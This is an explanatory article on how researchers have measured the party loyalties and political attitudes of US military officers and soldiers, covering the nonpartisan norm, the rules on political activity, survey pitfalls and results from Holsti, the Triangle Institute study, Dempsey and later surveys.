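# Measuring the Party Loyalties and Political Attitudes of Military Officers

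## What the nonpartisan norm asks of officers and what can be measured

The nonpartisan norm is the shared expectation that people in the military serve either party equally and keep their rank and office out of party politics. In the United States it applies most strongly to commissioned officers, who command the enlisted force and advise elected leaders. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to find out how closely American officers follow the norm by surveying officers at military schools, searching public records of donations and voter registration, and counting the retired generals who endorse presidential candidates. Interpreting their results requires knowing where the norm comes from, what the law adds to it, and how a survey can go wrong.

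### Standing armies and elected governments

A permanent army can overthrow the government that pays it, but a country cannot simply disarm it, because the same weapons and discipline protect everyone else from attack. In *Military Officers*, Owens (2015) treats as central to civil-military relations the dilemma of how to guarantee civilian control while keeping the armed forces able to provide security. Civilian control means that elected civilians decide and the military advises and obeys lawful orders. Officers can undermine it without a coup, and Owens quotes the historian Richard Kohn on quieter methods, such as leaking information, predicting nasty consequences or tailoring the advice that civilians receive. Elections between rival parties add a further difficulty, because the losing party has to trust the army not to shut it out of power for good, and the winning party has to count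 on obedience from officers who may have voted against it.

In March 1783, some officers of the Continental Army came close to defying Congress because they were angry that it had not paid the troops regularly. George Washington dissuaded them, and nine months later he resigned his commission before Congress. In *Politicization of the Military*, Urben (2025) of Georgetown University traces the nonpartisan norm to these events, though she concedes that practice was uneven for a long time afterwards. General Winfield Scott, for example, ran for president in 1852 while still serving.

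In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington set out the best-known theory of how to keep an army both strong and obedient. He distinguished two routes to civilian control. Under "subjective" control, civilians maximize their own power over the military, for instance by setting one part of it against another, as the Soviet Union did with its political officers. This can work, but it may make the army worse at fighting. Huntington preferred "objective" control, in which civilians let a professional officer corps run military affairs and, in return, the officers stay out of politics. Such a corps, Huntington wrote, "stands ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" that comes to power legitimately.

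The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that soldiers would stay so separate from politics. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he argued that nuclear weapons and new technology were making military work more like civilian work, and that senior officers increasingly managed large organizations and dealt with allies, which requires political judgment. He thought the military should become a "constabulary" force that is always ready, uses violence sparingly, and seeks stable international relations more than outright victory. Officers in such a force have to understand politics. Law, tradition, professional standards, and ties to civilian life all help keep them loyal, so the officer corps has to keep adapting as society changes.

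The choice between these theories affects how one interprets a survey that finds officers much more conservative than civilians. Huntington expected such a difference because he thought military work itself produced a conservative outlook. He worried instead about civilian groups drawing officers into their own political contests. A follower of Janowitz would worry sooner, because a wide civil-military gap (a measured difference in background, values or opinions between military people and civilians) suggests that the military's ties to society are weakening.

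Huntington's critics also object that "apolitical" is too broad a term. Owens separates three meanings of "political": seeking power at the expense of other institutions, taking part in making policy, and taking part in party politics. He thinks officers should avoid the first and third but cannot avoid making policy, because wars serve political ends and an officer who thinks only about winning battles may win them without serving those ends. Owens accepts officers taking their concerns to Congress, while the political scientist Risa Brooks, whom he is answering, counts such lobbying among the political activities that do more harm than good. Research on party loyalties mostly concerns party politics, which both agree officers should stay out of.

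### What the rules forbid and what they leave to custom

For much of American history, the nonpartisan norm had no rulebook. William Tecumseh Sherman, the Civil War general, wrote that no Army officer should form or express an opinion on party politics. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, did not vote while in uniform. When asked about his politics, he liked to say that his father was a Democrat, his mother was a Republican and he was an Episcopalian. The Hatch Act restricts the political activity of federal civilian employees but does not cover uniformed personnel. According to War on the Rocks' *It's Time to Revise Guidance On Political Activities*, the Pentagon issued its first detailed directive only in 1969 and revised it slightly in 1986, 1990, 2004 and 2008, all of them election years.

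The Department of Defense's *Political Activities by Members of the Armed Forces* (2008) is more permissive than a newcomer might expect. Members on active duty may vote, give a personal opinion of a candidate, donate money to a party or campaign, and join a political club. They may also attend the club's meetings and watch rallies as spectators if they are out of uniform. They may write a letter to the editor if it is not part of an organized campaign, but should add that the views are personal if readers could identify them as serving.

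The directive prohibits working for a party in public or putting official authority behind it. Members may not speak at a partisan gathering, publish an endorsement that solicits votes, help run a campaign, march in a partisan parade or use official influence to affect an election. Some of the distinctions are fine. For example, members may display a bumper sticker on a private car but not a large political sign. A catch-all clause also requires them to avoid any activity that people might reasonably see as linking the department to a partisan cause. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, makes violations punishable as failure to obey a regulation.

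Article 88 of the same code applies only to commissioned officers. FindLaw's *Contempt toward officials* gives the text, which makes it an offense to use "contemptuous words" about Congress, the president and vice president, the secretaries of defense and homeland security, the civilian heads of the military departments, or the governor and lawmakers of any state where the officer is serving or present. The article protects these offices whichever party holds them, but it does not cover contempt for a challenger who holds none of them. Urben recalls an Air Force major general who was reprimanded in the 1990s for calling President Bill Clinton "pot-smoking" and "womanizing" in a speech to a military audience. Civilians could say such things freely, but in *Parker v. Levy* (1974) the Supreme Court held that the military's need for obedience justified speech limits that would otherwise be unconstitutional,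 as Reason (2026) explains. The Court upheld the conviction of an officer who had publicly urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War.

Custom covers much of what the rules leave out. No rule required Marshall to refuse to vote, and current policy encourages service members to carry out the obligations of citizenship. Speech after retirement is the harder case. Omar Bradley, another Second World War general, thought a retired general should "turn in his tongue along with his suit". But the directive allows members who are not on active duty to do nearly everything it forbids to those who are, provided they are out of uniform and give no impression of official approval. A retired general who endorses a presidential candidate may therefore go against custom without breaking the directive.

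In 2026, courts considered whether the government can punish retired officers for what they say. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had censured Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator and retired Navy captain, for criticizing the administration and for a video reminding troops of their duty to disobey unlawful orders. Hegseth's letter also threatened Kelly's retired rank and pay. Kelly sued in January, and a federal judge blocked the punishment in February, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026). Courts had approved speech limits for serving members, but "no court has ever extended those principles to retired service members," the judge wrote (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*). The government appealed. At the hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg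 Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026).

Donations and party registration leave public records, and both are lawful for a serving officer. Researchers can use these records to learn which party officers prefer, but not to count violations of the rules.

### Four things to measure

Having a party preference is different from acting for that party in public, believing that officers should not do so, or behaving evenly when an order happens to favor one side. An officer can show any one of these without the others. A finding that most officers favor one party therefore does not by itself show that the norm has failed, though people often conclude that it does.

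Suppose a colonel has been a Republican since college and votes in every election. Nobody on her staff knows her party, and she has carried out the orders of presidents of both parties with equal care. She has violated neither Huntington's standard nor the directive. A survey of party identification, which asks people which party they belong to or feel close to, would still count her as a Republican.

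Suppose instead that Marsh has no party, but speaks in uniform at a rally for an old friend who is running for Congress. She has committed a public partisan act and breached the directive, though the survey would list her as an independent. Or suppose she sincerely agrees that officers should keep their politics to themselves, but on a Saturday night shares a crude joke about the president with four hundred people online. The joke would appear on her account, but her questionnaire would record only her support for the norm.

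In another version, Marsh thinks the norm is old-fashioned and tells an interviewer that generals should be free to endorse whomever they like. Yet when a president she despises orders her brigade to move, it moves as fast as it would for a president she admires. Conversely, a Marsh with no party, no public opinions and a firm belief in the norm might still carry out one administration's orders slowly because she thinks they are bad for the Army. This would look partisan from outside and would affect elected government in the same way as partisan resistance.

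Evenness under orders matters most to elected government and is the hardest of these things to observe. An officer is even-handed if he would respond in the same way to the same lawful order from either party, but the two parties seldom give the same order, so his responses can rarely be compared. Evenness does not always mean obedience. Under the U.S. Code's *Troops at polls* section, an officer who brings armed troops to a polling place commits a crime and can go to prison for up to five years, unless force is needed to repel armed enemies of the United States. An even-handed Colonel Marsh would refuse an order to break this law, whichever party would gain from it.

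Urben's definition of politicization also includes cases in which people merely perceive the military as aligned with a party. An army that treated both parties identically could still lose the trust of one of them. Scholars dispute how much of the blame for politicization belongs to politicians, officers or the public.

### How to read a survey of officers

The U.S. Code's *Polling armed forces* section makes it a federal crime for anyone to poll members of the armed forces about which candidate they choose or voted for, or to publish the results of such a poll, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. Academic surveys of officers have usually asked about party identification instead, which is a reasonable but imperfect substitute, since a lifelong Republican can vote for a Democrat.

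The wording of that question changes the answer. Many people who first say "independent" will, when asked again, say they feel closer to one party. Survey researchers call them leaners. Suppose that, of 100 officers, 45 say Republican, 15 say Democrat and 40 say independent, and that 20 of the independents lean Republican, 10 lean Democratic and 10 lean neither way. Counting leaners as members of the party they lean toward raises the Republican share from 45% to 65% and lowers the independent share from 40% to 10%. Comparing two surveys that treat leaners differently can therefore suggest a trend when officers' loyalties haven't changed.

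Survey results also depend on who received the questionnaire and who answered it. A sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw the people they ask. For officers, it has often been the student roll of a war college, a school for mid-career and senior officers on the path to promotion. The Triangle Institute study of the late 1990s also drew heavily on officers at military schools. Such a frame contains many future generals and hardly any lieutenants. The response rate is the share of the people asked who answered. A low rate biases the results if those who reply differ from those who don't, which is plausible when the subject is politics and the respondents' employer disapproves of talking about it.

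Officers who do reply may give the answers they think are expected of them, which is called social desirability bias. Every officer has heard that the military stays out of politics, so some will claim to be independent when they are not, and more will endorse the norm than privately believe in it. Anonymity helps if respondents believe their answers really are anonymous.

The margin of error deals with something else, the luck of the draw. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen respondents give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is

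1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose 278 officers answer and 55% of them say they are Republicans. *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Dividing by 278 and taking the square root gives about 0.030, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.058, or roughly 6 percentage points. The range therefore runs from 49% to 61%. If researchers repeated the survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the ranges they calculated would contain the true share. They would need four times as many officers to halve the margin. A difference of less than about 8 points between two surveys of this size could easily be due to chance.

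The formula assumes a random sample, but a war college class is not a random sample of the officer corps. The formula also does not account for people who never replied. Suppose the 278 were all who answered out of 1,000 randomly chosen officers, a response rate of 28%, and that only 40% of the 722 who did not reply were Republicans. The true share among the 1,000 would be about 44%, well below the bottom of the calculated range. Sending out ten times as many questionnaires would not reduce this error.

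## Surveys of officers chosen for promotion

The longest record of American officers' party loyalties began as a study of foreign policy. The political scientists Ole Holsti and James Rosenau surveyed American leaders every four years from 1976 to 1996 to learn how the Vietnam War had changed their thinking. *Foreign Policy Leadership Project, 1976-1996* (Holsti and Rosenau 1999) describes a questionnaire mailed to people in *Who's Who*, labor leaders, diplomats, journalists, politicians, clergy, and people at the Department of Defense and the National War College. Most questions were about topics such as containing communism, foreign aid and the causes of war, but the background questions also asked for the respondent's party and political leaning.

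*The Structure of Foreign Policy Attitudes among American Leaders* reports responses from 2,282 leaders in 1976, 2,502 in 1980 and 2,515 in 1984. These totals combine all occupations surveyed, and officers were one of several groups.

### From independents to Republicans, 1976 to 1996

In 1976, 46% of the senior officers who replied called themselves independents and 33% Republicans. By 1996, independents had fallen to 22% and Republicans had risen to 67%, according to *A Politicized Military?*, a summary of Holsti's findings in The Wilson Quarterly. Urben adds that 74% of the officers named a party in 1996, which leaves about 7% for the Democrats. Fewer than half had named a party in 1976, so Democrats made up at most about 17% then. The 24-point fall in independents matches most of the Republicans' 34-point gain.

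Chance cannot explain a change of this size. Even if only 100 officers had answered in each year, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, roughly half the fall in independents. A bigger worry is that the mix of respondents may have changed, because Holsti and Rosenau altered their list somewhat from one survey to the next.

Officers' descriptions of their own ideology changed less evenly than their party labels. The share calling themselves "somewhat liberal" fell from 14% in 1976 to 3% in 1996. But the "very conservative" share also fell, from a high of 17% in 1984 to 10% in 1996, while the number of Republicans kept rising. On some policy questions, officers and civilian leaders moved closer together. In 1976, 56% of officers and 64% of civilian leaders thought it vital to enlist the United Nations in settling international disputes. By 1996, about 77% of both groups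 did.

In *A Widening Gap between the U.S. Military and Civilian Society?*, Holsti (1998) concluded that the ideological gap between the military and civilians had grown a good deal, mainly because officers increasingly identified with conservative Republicanism. According to The Wilson Quarterly, he thought such partisanship was probably unprecedented in American history. He also doubted that the usual remedies, such as bringing back conscription or reopening officer training programs at elite universities, were practical.

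### The Triangle Institute study

In 1997, Secretary of Defense William Cohen warned of "a chasm developing between the military and civilian worlds". Both sides of the resulting argument relied mostly on anecdotes. To provide better evidence, Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, and Richard Kohn, a historian at the University of North Carolina, directed a large study through the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a consortium of faculty from three North Carolina universities. Holsti joined them.

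*The Gap* (Feaver and Kohn) reports that the team surveyed some 4,900 Americans in three groups: officers whom the services had identified for promotion or advancement, influential civilians, and the general public. Okros, Hill and Pinch (2008), who later gave an adapted questionnaire to Canadian officers, describe in *Between 9/11 and Kandahar* how the team surveyed each group. About 1,100 officers answered between the fall of 1998 and the spring of 1999, some in person and some electronically. Most were attending staff colleges, war colleges or the "capstone" course for new generals and admirals. Almost 1,000 prominent civilians answered by mail. The team selected them in the same way as the earlier foreign policy surveys had, so that it could compare results over time. Just over 1,000 members of the public answered a shorter version by telephone.

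Those three groups total about 3,100 people. *From Citizen Soldier to Secular Saint* (Bryant, Swaney and Urben, 2021) reports that West Point cadets also took part, and the larger total probably includes them. All these figures count people who answered, so they don't show how many declined or whether those who declined were less partisan than those who answered.

Using the questionnaire, which had more than 250 items, Feaver and Kohn found that officers were much more conservative than civilian leaders but no more conservative than the general public. On social values, officers fell between civilian leaders and the public. These answers do not suggest a far-right officer corps. Most officers opposed removing controversial books from public libraries, including 89% for anti-religious books, 94% for pro-communist books and 82% for pro-homosexuality books. A random sample of the public would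 have shown less support for free speech.

Okros and colleagues also report that about 74% of the American officers favored permitting prayer in public schools, and 44% wanted to bar homosexuals from teaching in them. Only 10% supported banning the death penalty. Yet 65% would have left abortion decisions to women and their doctors, and 69% favored restricting handgun sales.

Officers and civilian leaders differed less in religion than many people had assumed. About a fifth of each group prayed between once a week and several times a day, though officers were somewhat more likely to take the Bible literally (18% against 11%). The groups disagreed much more about letting gays and lesbians serve openly, which 76% of officers opposed and more than half of each civilian group favored.

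Officers also had a low opinion of civilian morals. Bryant, Swaney and Urben recall that 77% of the military leaders in the study thought society would be better off if it adopted more of the military's values and customs. Civilian leaders were also pessimistic about society but did not believe the military could help.

The widest gap may have been over casualties. The researchers asked how many American deaths would be acceptable in several imagined operations. To stop Iraq from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, officers would accept about 5,000 deaths, civilian leaders about 17,000, members of the public who had not served in the military more than 25,000, and those who had served 40,000. Feaver and Kohn suspected that officers either lacked confidence in political leaders or feared that casualties would make any operation look like a failure.

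Kohn told the Duke Chronicle that the researchers had no direct evidence that the civil-military gap was widening. A single survey cannot show a trend unless someone asked the same question before. Holsti's earlier surveys had included questions about party and some of the same foreign and domestic policy issues.

Among the officers, 64% were Republicans and 27% were independents or named no party. Republicans outnumbered Democrats eight to one, which puts the Democrats at about 8%. Civilian leaders and the public were each split about evenly between the parties.

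Feaver and Kohn warned that people had misunderstood this finding. They had asked no other questions about partisanship, so they had no systematic evidence that officers who named a party were also more active on its behalf. They had only anecdotes of senior officers telling subordinates which party they belonged to, or criticizing a party in letters to newspapers. The Triangle study therefore measured party preference but very little partisan conduct.

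Even so, Feaver and Kohn thought the preference could do harm. They argued that if people came to see the military as one more interest group, it would lose public support, and civilian leaders would trust its advice less. Holsti similarly warned in the Duke Chronicle that it was not in the military's interest to let the public label it as partisan. Both arguments are about how other people see officers, so a survey of officers cannot test them.

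### Advising and insisting

The study's other well-known finding was that majorities of the officers thought the military should "insist" on its view about several parts of civilian leaders' decisions to use force. These included setting the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire), developing an exit strategy and choosing which kinds of units to send.

Twenty years later, Bryant, Swaney and Urben's questionnaire included an item on the same decisions, with much the same wording. For each decision, respondents choose whether the military's proper role is to be neutral, advise, advocate or insist, or they choose "no opinion." The item includes no explanation of how insisting differs from advocating.

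Feaver and Kohn took the answers to show that officers were reluctant to accept that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. The traditional view is that officers may argue strongly in private but must then carry out the decision. George Marshall, for example, opposed the invasion of North Africa in 1942 but did not consider resigning over it. Feaver and Kohn also thought that threats to resign would politicize the military, because civilians who feared them would promote only officers they expected to comply.

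Many of the officers the two directors briefed disagreed, arguing that civilian leaders knew less and less about military affairs and that generals could have averted the Vietnam disaster by speaking out. Several cited *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), in which H.R. McMaster criticized the Joint Chiefs of Staff of the Vietnam years. Feaver and Kohn replied that McMaster had faulted the chiefs for failing to give their best advice, not for failing to make the president follow it. One of the most senior officers they briefed also thought the mid-level officers were mistaken about the Oval Office, saying, "That is not how it works at that level."

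Some respondents may have meant only that a general should repeat an unwelcome point until the president understands it. That reading makes the finding less alarming, but it does not fit all the answers. Nearly half of the officers said they would leave the service if senior leaders did not "stand up for what is right in military policy", compared with slightly more than a quarter who said they would leave if gays and lesbians could serve openly.

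Later surveys suggest that party affects these answers. Urben surveyed officers and cadets between 2009 and 2020, and Corless's review of her book *Party, Politics, and the Post-9/11 Army* (2021) reports that officers who identified with a party tended to favor advising when that party held power and insisting when the other party did. Comparing officers' answers under each party comes closer than party identification to measuring whether they treat both parties evenly, but the answers still concern what officers think generals should do, not what generals have done.

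Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was president during the Triangle survey, and Republicans outnumbered Democrats eight to one among the officers who answered the question. Some of their insistence may have been a reaction to his administration that would have faded under a Republican. Feaver and Kohn surveyed officers under only one president, so their data cannot separate a lasting professional belief from a partisan one.

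### Officer surveys since 2009

In 2009 Heidi Urben, then an Army officer, surveyed a random sample of Army officers. The World's *West Point professor says centrists outnumber partisans US military* (2013) reports that about 60% identified with the Republican Party, close to the Triangle figure. Urben also asked how strongly they identified with it, and most of these Republicans were weak partisans or independents who leaned Republican, so the officer corps may contain rather few committed party members.

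Susan Bryant, an Army colonel, and Brett Swaney, a research analyst, surveyed 278 senior officers between October 2016 and February 2017, a period that included the presidential election. The officers ranged from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, or the naval equivalents, and were attending senior courses at National Defense University in Washington or had recently finished its course for new generals. In *Deconstructing the “Warrior Caste”* (2017), Bryant and Swaney report that 55% were Republicans, 10% Democrats, 3% Libertarians and 32% independents. They compare these results with Gallup figures for the general public of 26% Republican, 29% Democratic and 40% independent.

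The group was also 94% male, 89% white and 95% Christian. Women seemed more likely than men to be Democrats, but there were too few women to draw a conclusion. Bryant and Swaney said the number of independents was much higher than in earlier surveys. They suggested that officers might be following the general public in giving up party labels, or distancing themselves from an ugly campaign.

Bryant and Swaney then joined Urben for a larger survey, which ran in seven waves from December 2017 to March 2020. The three received answers from 1,218 people: 621 officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels or their naval equivalents, and 597 West Point cadets. They asked respondents to place themselves on a seven-point scale from "strong Democrat" to "strong Republican", with separate answers for independents who leaned toward each party.

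The article puts Democrats at 20% of the sample. Its tables give each party's answers to a hundredth of a percent, which is precise enough to work out the size of each group. The percentages fit 673 Republicans, 255 Democrats and 242 independents, or about 55%, 21% and 20% of the sample.

Respondents' views of civilians varied by party. Thirty-one percent of the Republicans and 15% of the Democrats agreed that military culture was generally superior to the rest of society, while 64% of the Republicans and 79% of the Democrats thought it good for the military to look like and reflect society. Rank mattered more than party on whether civilians should criticize the military. Thirty percent of the cadets thought that people who had not served generally shouldn't question or criticize it, compared with 11% of the officers.

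A study by other researchers, *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?*, returned to foreign policy, the subject with which Holsti had started. It compared the views of 470 active-duty officers with those of a representative sample of the public on topics including the proper role of military force and the causes and costs of future wars. The results supported parts of Huntington's contrast between a liberal society and a conservative "military mind", but some of the differences between officers and the public did not fit it. Like Holsti's finding on the United Nations, these exceptions are a reason not to infer an officer's views on foreign policy from a party label.

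### Comparing the party figures

The surveys that report party differ in whom they reached and how they handled leaners. All figures below are percentages.

| Survey | Who answered | Party wording | Leaners | Rep. | Dem. | Ind. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holsti, 1976 | Senior officers, by mail | Party or independent | Not shown separately | 33 | Under 17 | 46 |
| Holsti, 1996 | Senior officers, by mail | Party or independent | Not shown separately | 67 | About 7 | 22 |
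| Triangle Institute (Feaver and Kohn), 1998–99 | About 1,100 officers, mostly at military colleges | Party, independent or none | Not shown separately | 64 | About 8 | 27 |
| Urben's Army survey (The World), 2009 | Random sample of Army officers | Party and strength of attachment | Probably counted as partisans | About 60 | – | – |
| National Defense University (Bryant and Swaney), 2016–17 | 278 senior officers | Republican, Democrat, Libertarian or independent | Not shown separately | 55 | 10 | 32 |
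| Bryant, Swaney and Urben, 2017–20 | 621 officers and 597 cadets | Seven-point scale | Offered as answers; grouping not explained | About 55 | About 21 | About 20 |

Bryant and Swaney's "large jump" in independents is the easiest claim to test. The Triangle study had 27% independents among about 1,100 officers, and they had 32% among 278. The margin of error for a difference between two shares is

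1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

The first term under the root is 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,100, or about 0.00018, and the second is 0.32 × 0.68 / 278, or about 0.00078. The square root of their sum is 0.031, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.061, or about 6 points. The share of independents rose by only 5 points, so the rise does not exceed sampling error. The true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 11.

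The Republican share fell from 64% to 55%, a drop of 9 points, which exceeds the margin of error of about 6.5 points. This is some evidence that the officer corps had become less Republican, but the formula for the margin assumes random samples of the same population, and the Triangle sample included more junior officers from the staff colleges. Bryant and Swaney also offered "Libertarian" as an answer, which may have attracted a few officers who would otherwise have said Republican.

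A December 2015 survey gives another reason for caution. *Think Before You Post* (Urben, 2016) describes it as a study of social media that covered more than 500 National Defense University students and West Point cadets. *Poll Shows Drop In Conservative Military Officers* (Read) gives its party split as 54% Republican, 24% Democrat and 14% independent. Combined with the later surveys, these figures would mean that the independent share rose from 14% to 32% in about a year and then fell to 20%, while the Republican share stayed at 54% or 55%.

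Officers' loyalties are unlikely to have swung that much. The two surveys with fewer independents and more Democrats both included cadets, and they probably both counted at least some leaners as party members. Differences in sample and wording could explain all of the rises and falls, but they could also hide a real change.

The fall in independents between 1976 and 1996 is much better supported, since it is large and comes from one project. Combining figures from different questionnaires is not a sound way to extend that trend past 2000. Urben writes that the trend toward partisan identification has persisted, and a majority of respondents named a party in every later survey in the table, but it is unclear whether that majority has grown or shrunk.

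All of these surveys also leave out enlisted soldiers, who make up most of the military. Jason Dempsey's survey of the Army included them.

### Why officers became more Republican

Officers usually reach a war college after fifteen to twenty years of service. Most of the officers Holsti surveyed in 1976 had joined around 1960, during the draft, and most of those he surveyed in 1996 had joined in the late 1970s, after the draft ended in 1973. Very few people could have been in both groups, so the whole shift could have happened without any officer changing parties.

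The end of the draft is therefore a plausible cause. Under the draft, some young men became officers because they expected to have to serve anyway. Once service was voluntary, those who joined wanted a military career, and they may have been more conservative to begin with.

Feaver and Kohn also point to the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan expanded the military and more young people both called themselves Republicans and were interested in joining it. But an officer who joined in 1984 would have had only twelve years of service in 1996, too few for most war colleges, so Reagan-era recruits can explain little of the shift that Holsti measured. They may help explain why Republicans remained a majority afterwards.

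Feaver and Kohn also found that the gap in opinion between officers and civilian leaders was narrower at the lowest ranks, which entry alone does not explain. The gap persisted after they allowed for differences in background such as sex and race. They suggested that the military might selectively attract and promote a certain kind of officer. If liberal officers left early or missed promotion, the senior ranks would become more conservative than the junior ones. But the same pattern would appear if officers grew more conservative as they served, or if the newest recruits were more liberal than earlier ones.

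The survey by Bryant, Swaney and Urben gives some indirect evidence about who might leave. In it, 81% of Republicans said they would encourage a young person close to them to join the military, compared with 67% of Democrats and 63% of independents. Independents were also the least likely to say they were proud of their service. If less enthusiastic people leave sooner, the military would lose independents at least as fast as Democrats, which would fit the long decline in independents. However, people who would encourage others to join may not plan to stay themselves, and about half of the respondents were cadets who had barely started their careers.

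Surveys of officers chosen for promotion provide especially weak evidence about promotion itself, because they leave out everyone who was not chosen. To find out whether Democrats advance more slowly, researchers would need to compare officers who were promoted with officers of the same age and record who weren't.

Some officers surely did change their minds. Feaver and Kohn list the aftermath of Vietnam among the causes of the shift, and an officer who blamed Democrats for the war's failure or for hostility to the military afterwards might well have left the party. The 2017–20 questionnaire included questions on whether respondents had become more or less attached to either party since joining and on their parents' party. These help separate people who were already Republicans when they joined from those who became Republicans later, although people often misremember their earlier opinions.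 Surveying the same officers repeatedly over their careers would be better.

The parties also changed, which may be the most underrated explanation. Feaver and Kohn write that Democrats abandoned the military while Republicans embraced it. An officer could keep the same opinions for twenty years and still end up feeling more at home among Republicans. Two findings support this. The officers in the Triangle study were no more conservative than the general public, yet they were overwhelmingly Republican while the public was evenly split, so ideology alone cannot explain their party loyalties. In Holsti's surveys, the "very conservative" share of officers fell between 1984 and 1996 as the Republican share rose.

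Part of the shift may also have come from officers becoming more willing to name a party on a questionnaire. A colonel in 1976 who usually voted Republican might have written "independent" because he thought officers should not have a party. If later officers felt less bound by that custom, more of them would have declared themselves Republicans even if their private preferences were the same. Holsti's figures cannot rule this out, because they do not show how many of the 46% leaned toward a party.

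Promotion could come to matter more among these causes than it has in the past if party loyalty began to affect who becomes a general. Urben reports that Donald Trump fired fifteen senior generals and admirals in the first eight months of his second term, and she argues that such purges in effect create loyalty tests for those who remain. Detecting a change would require comparing the party loyalties of senior officers before and after the firings, but the latest figures in the table date from March 2020.

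## Surveys that reach the whole force

Officers make up about 14% of the Army, and those ranked major or above only about 6%. War college surveys draw on these higher-ranking officers, but people have often assumed that everyone in uniform shares their politics. In 2004 Jason Dempsey, an infantry officer studying for a doctorate at Columbia University, tried to find out whether sergeants and privates held the same views.

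### Dempsey's random sample of the Army

Dempsey drew soldiers at random from the Army's personnel database and mailed them a questionnaire. He reported 1,189 responses, a rate of 45%, in an analysis for the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2006). The Pentagon's online survey of 35,000 active-duty members later in 2004 had a 39% response rate, according to the Defense Manpower Data Center's *December 2004 Status of Forces Survey of Active-Duty Members* (2005).

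Dempsey left out generals and command sergeants major because there were too few of them to stay anonymous. He also left out the two lowest grades of private, who were mostly in their first year and hard to reach, and soldiers then in a combat zone. Excluding this last group mattered less because 32% of respondents had already served in Iraq or Afghanistan. He weighted the answers to match the ranks he had sampled.

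On a seven-point ideology scale, 63% of officers placed themselves on the conservative side, compared with 32% of enlisted soldiers. Another 23% of enlisted soldiers were liberal and 45% were moderate, according to Dempsey's *Private Opinions* (The New Republic, 2008). Civilians who had never served were similar to enlisted soldiers, at 37% conservative, 24% liberal and 39% moderate or undecided.

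The word "conservative" may also have a particular meaning among officers. A third of the officers who gave consistently liberal answers on social issues and spending still called themselves conservative. Dempsey suggested that calling oneself conservative was partly a custom of the officer corps.

Party was harder to measure because restrictions on the survey kept Dempsey from asking about it. According to Columbia Magazine's *You and Whose Army?*, he estimated each soldier's party from the answers to his 81 items, which covered subjects such as affirmative action, health care, the death penalty and religion. By this estimate, two-thirds of officers and 37% of enlisted soldiers were Republicans or Democrats. Among the public, 65% named one of those parties.

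Democrats made up 11% of the Army and 33% of civilians. Since 43% of soldiers and 65% of civilians had a party affiliation, about 32% of each group was Republican. The Army as a whole was therefore no more Republican than the civilian population, but its share of Democrats was only a third as large.

In Washington Monthly, Jim Golby, an Army major who taught at West Point, reports that 9% of junior enlisted soldiers, 12% of sergeants, 19% of lieutenants and 11% of colonels were Democrats. Enlisted soldiers were no more Democratic than officers, but far more of them had no party.

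Golby also warns that an algorithm produced these estimates. They work only if opinions are related to party in the Army as they are elsewhere, so they could easily be wrong about officers who hold liberal opinions but call themselves conservatives. The algorithm might also classify soldiers with moderate opinions as unattached to a party when they would have named one if asked.

Other evidence supports the general pattern, if not the exact percentages. Inbody (2009) surveyed enlisted personnel for *Grand Army of the Republic or Grand Army of the Republicans?* and found about the same proportion of Republicans as among the public, half as many Democrats, and three to four times as many independents. Among those who named a party, there were 1.7 Republicans for every Democrat, compared with 0.95 among civilians.

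Much of the ideological difference between the Army and the public comes from the demographic makeup of the force. Dempsey built a "virtual army" by weighting civilian survey respondents to resemble soldiers demographically, and Golby reports that few differences remained between these civilians and actual soldiers. But Dempsey found that officers were more conservative than enlisted soldiers even after controlling for race and sex.

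Dempsey also found enlisted soldiers less active in politics than civilians. Officers took part at about the same rate as the public, according to Donnithorne's review of Dempsey's book *Our Army* (2010). A Pentagon survey covering the same year as Dempsey's findings seems to contradict him. Nearly 80% of service members voted or tried to vote in 2004, compared with 64% of the public, according to the Washington Post's *Military survey reports 80 percent voting rate*. But the military figure includes failed attempts, and people who care about voting are more likely to fill in a survey about it.

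The Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP), the Pentagon office that ran the survey, later made a better comparison by accounting for demographics. It put turnout in the 2014 midterm elections at 23% among active-duty members, 51% among civilians, and 25% among civilians with the same demographic mix as the military (FVAP 2015). Low turnout in the ranks is therefore weak evidence that troops are keeping out of politics on principle.

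### The Annenberg survey

In the same year, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reached troops without a military list. Their National Annenberg Election Survey was already interviewing large numbers of Americans by telephone. The researchers kept the phone numbers of respondents who said that they or a family member served, and called them back between September 22 and October 5, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll Shows Support for Bush in Military*.

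The callbacks produced 655 interviews. When the person who had served was unavailable, a relative answered, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Service Men and Women Upbeat on Bush, War In Iraq, Economy*. The interviewers asked about party but not about voting intention, because of the federal law on polling troops.

Outside the Beltway's *Annenberg Military Climate Survey* reports that 43% of this sample were Republicans, compared with 28% of the public; 19% were Democrats, compared with 34%; and 28% were independents, compared with 27%. The 15-point difference in Republicans is well outside the survey's 4-point margin of error. Annenberg, like Dempsey and Inbody, found a smaller share of Democrats than among the public, but unlike them it found a larger share of Republicans and no surplus of independents.

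The relatives in the Annenberg sample probably don't explain its extra Republicans, because they viewed President George W. Bush less favorably than the service members did. Interest in politics is a likelier reason, since the respondents had agreed to two political interviews and 94% said they intended to vote. Annenberg also covered all the services, including the Guard and reserves, and asked directly about party.

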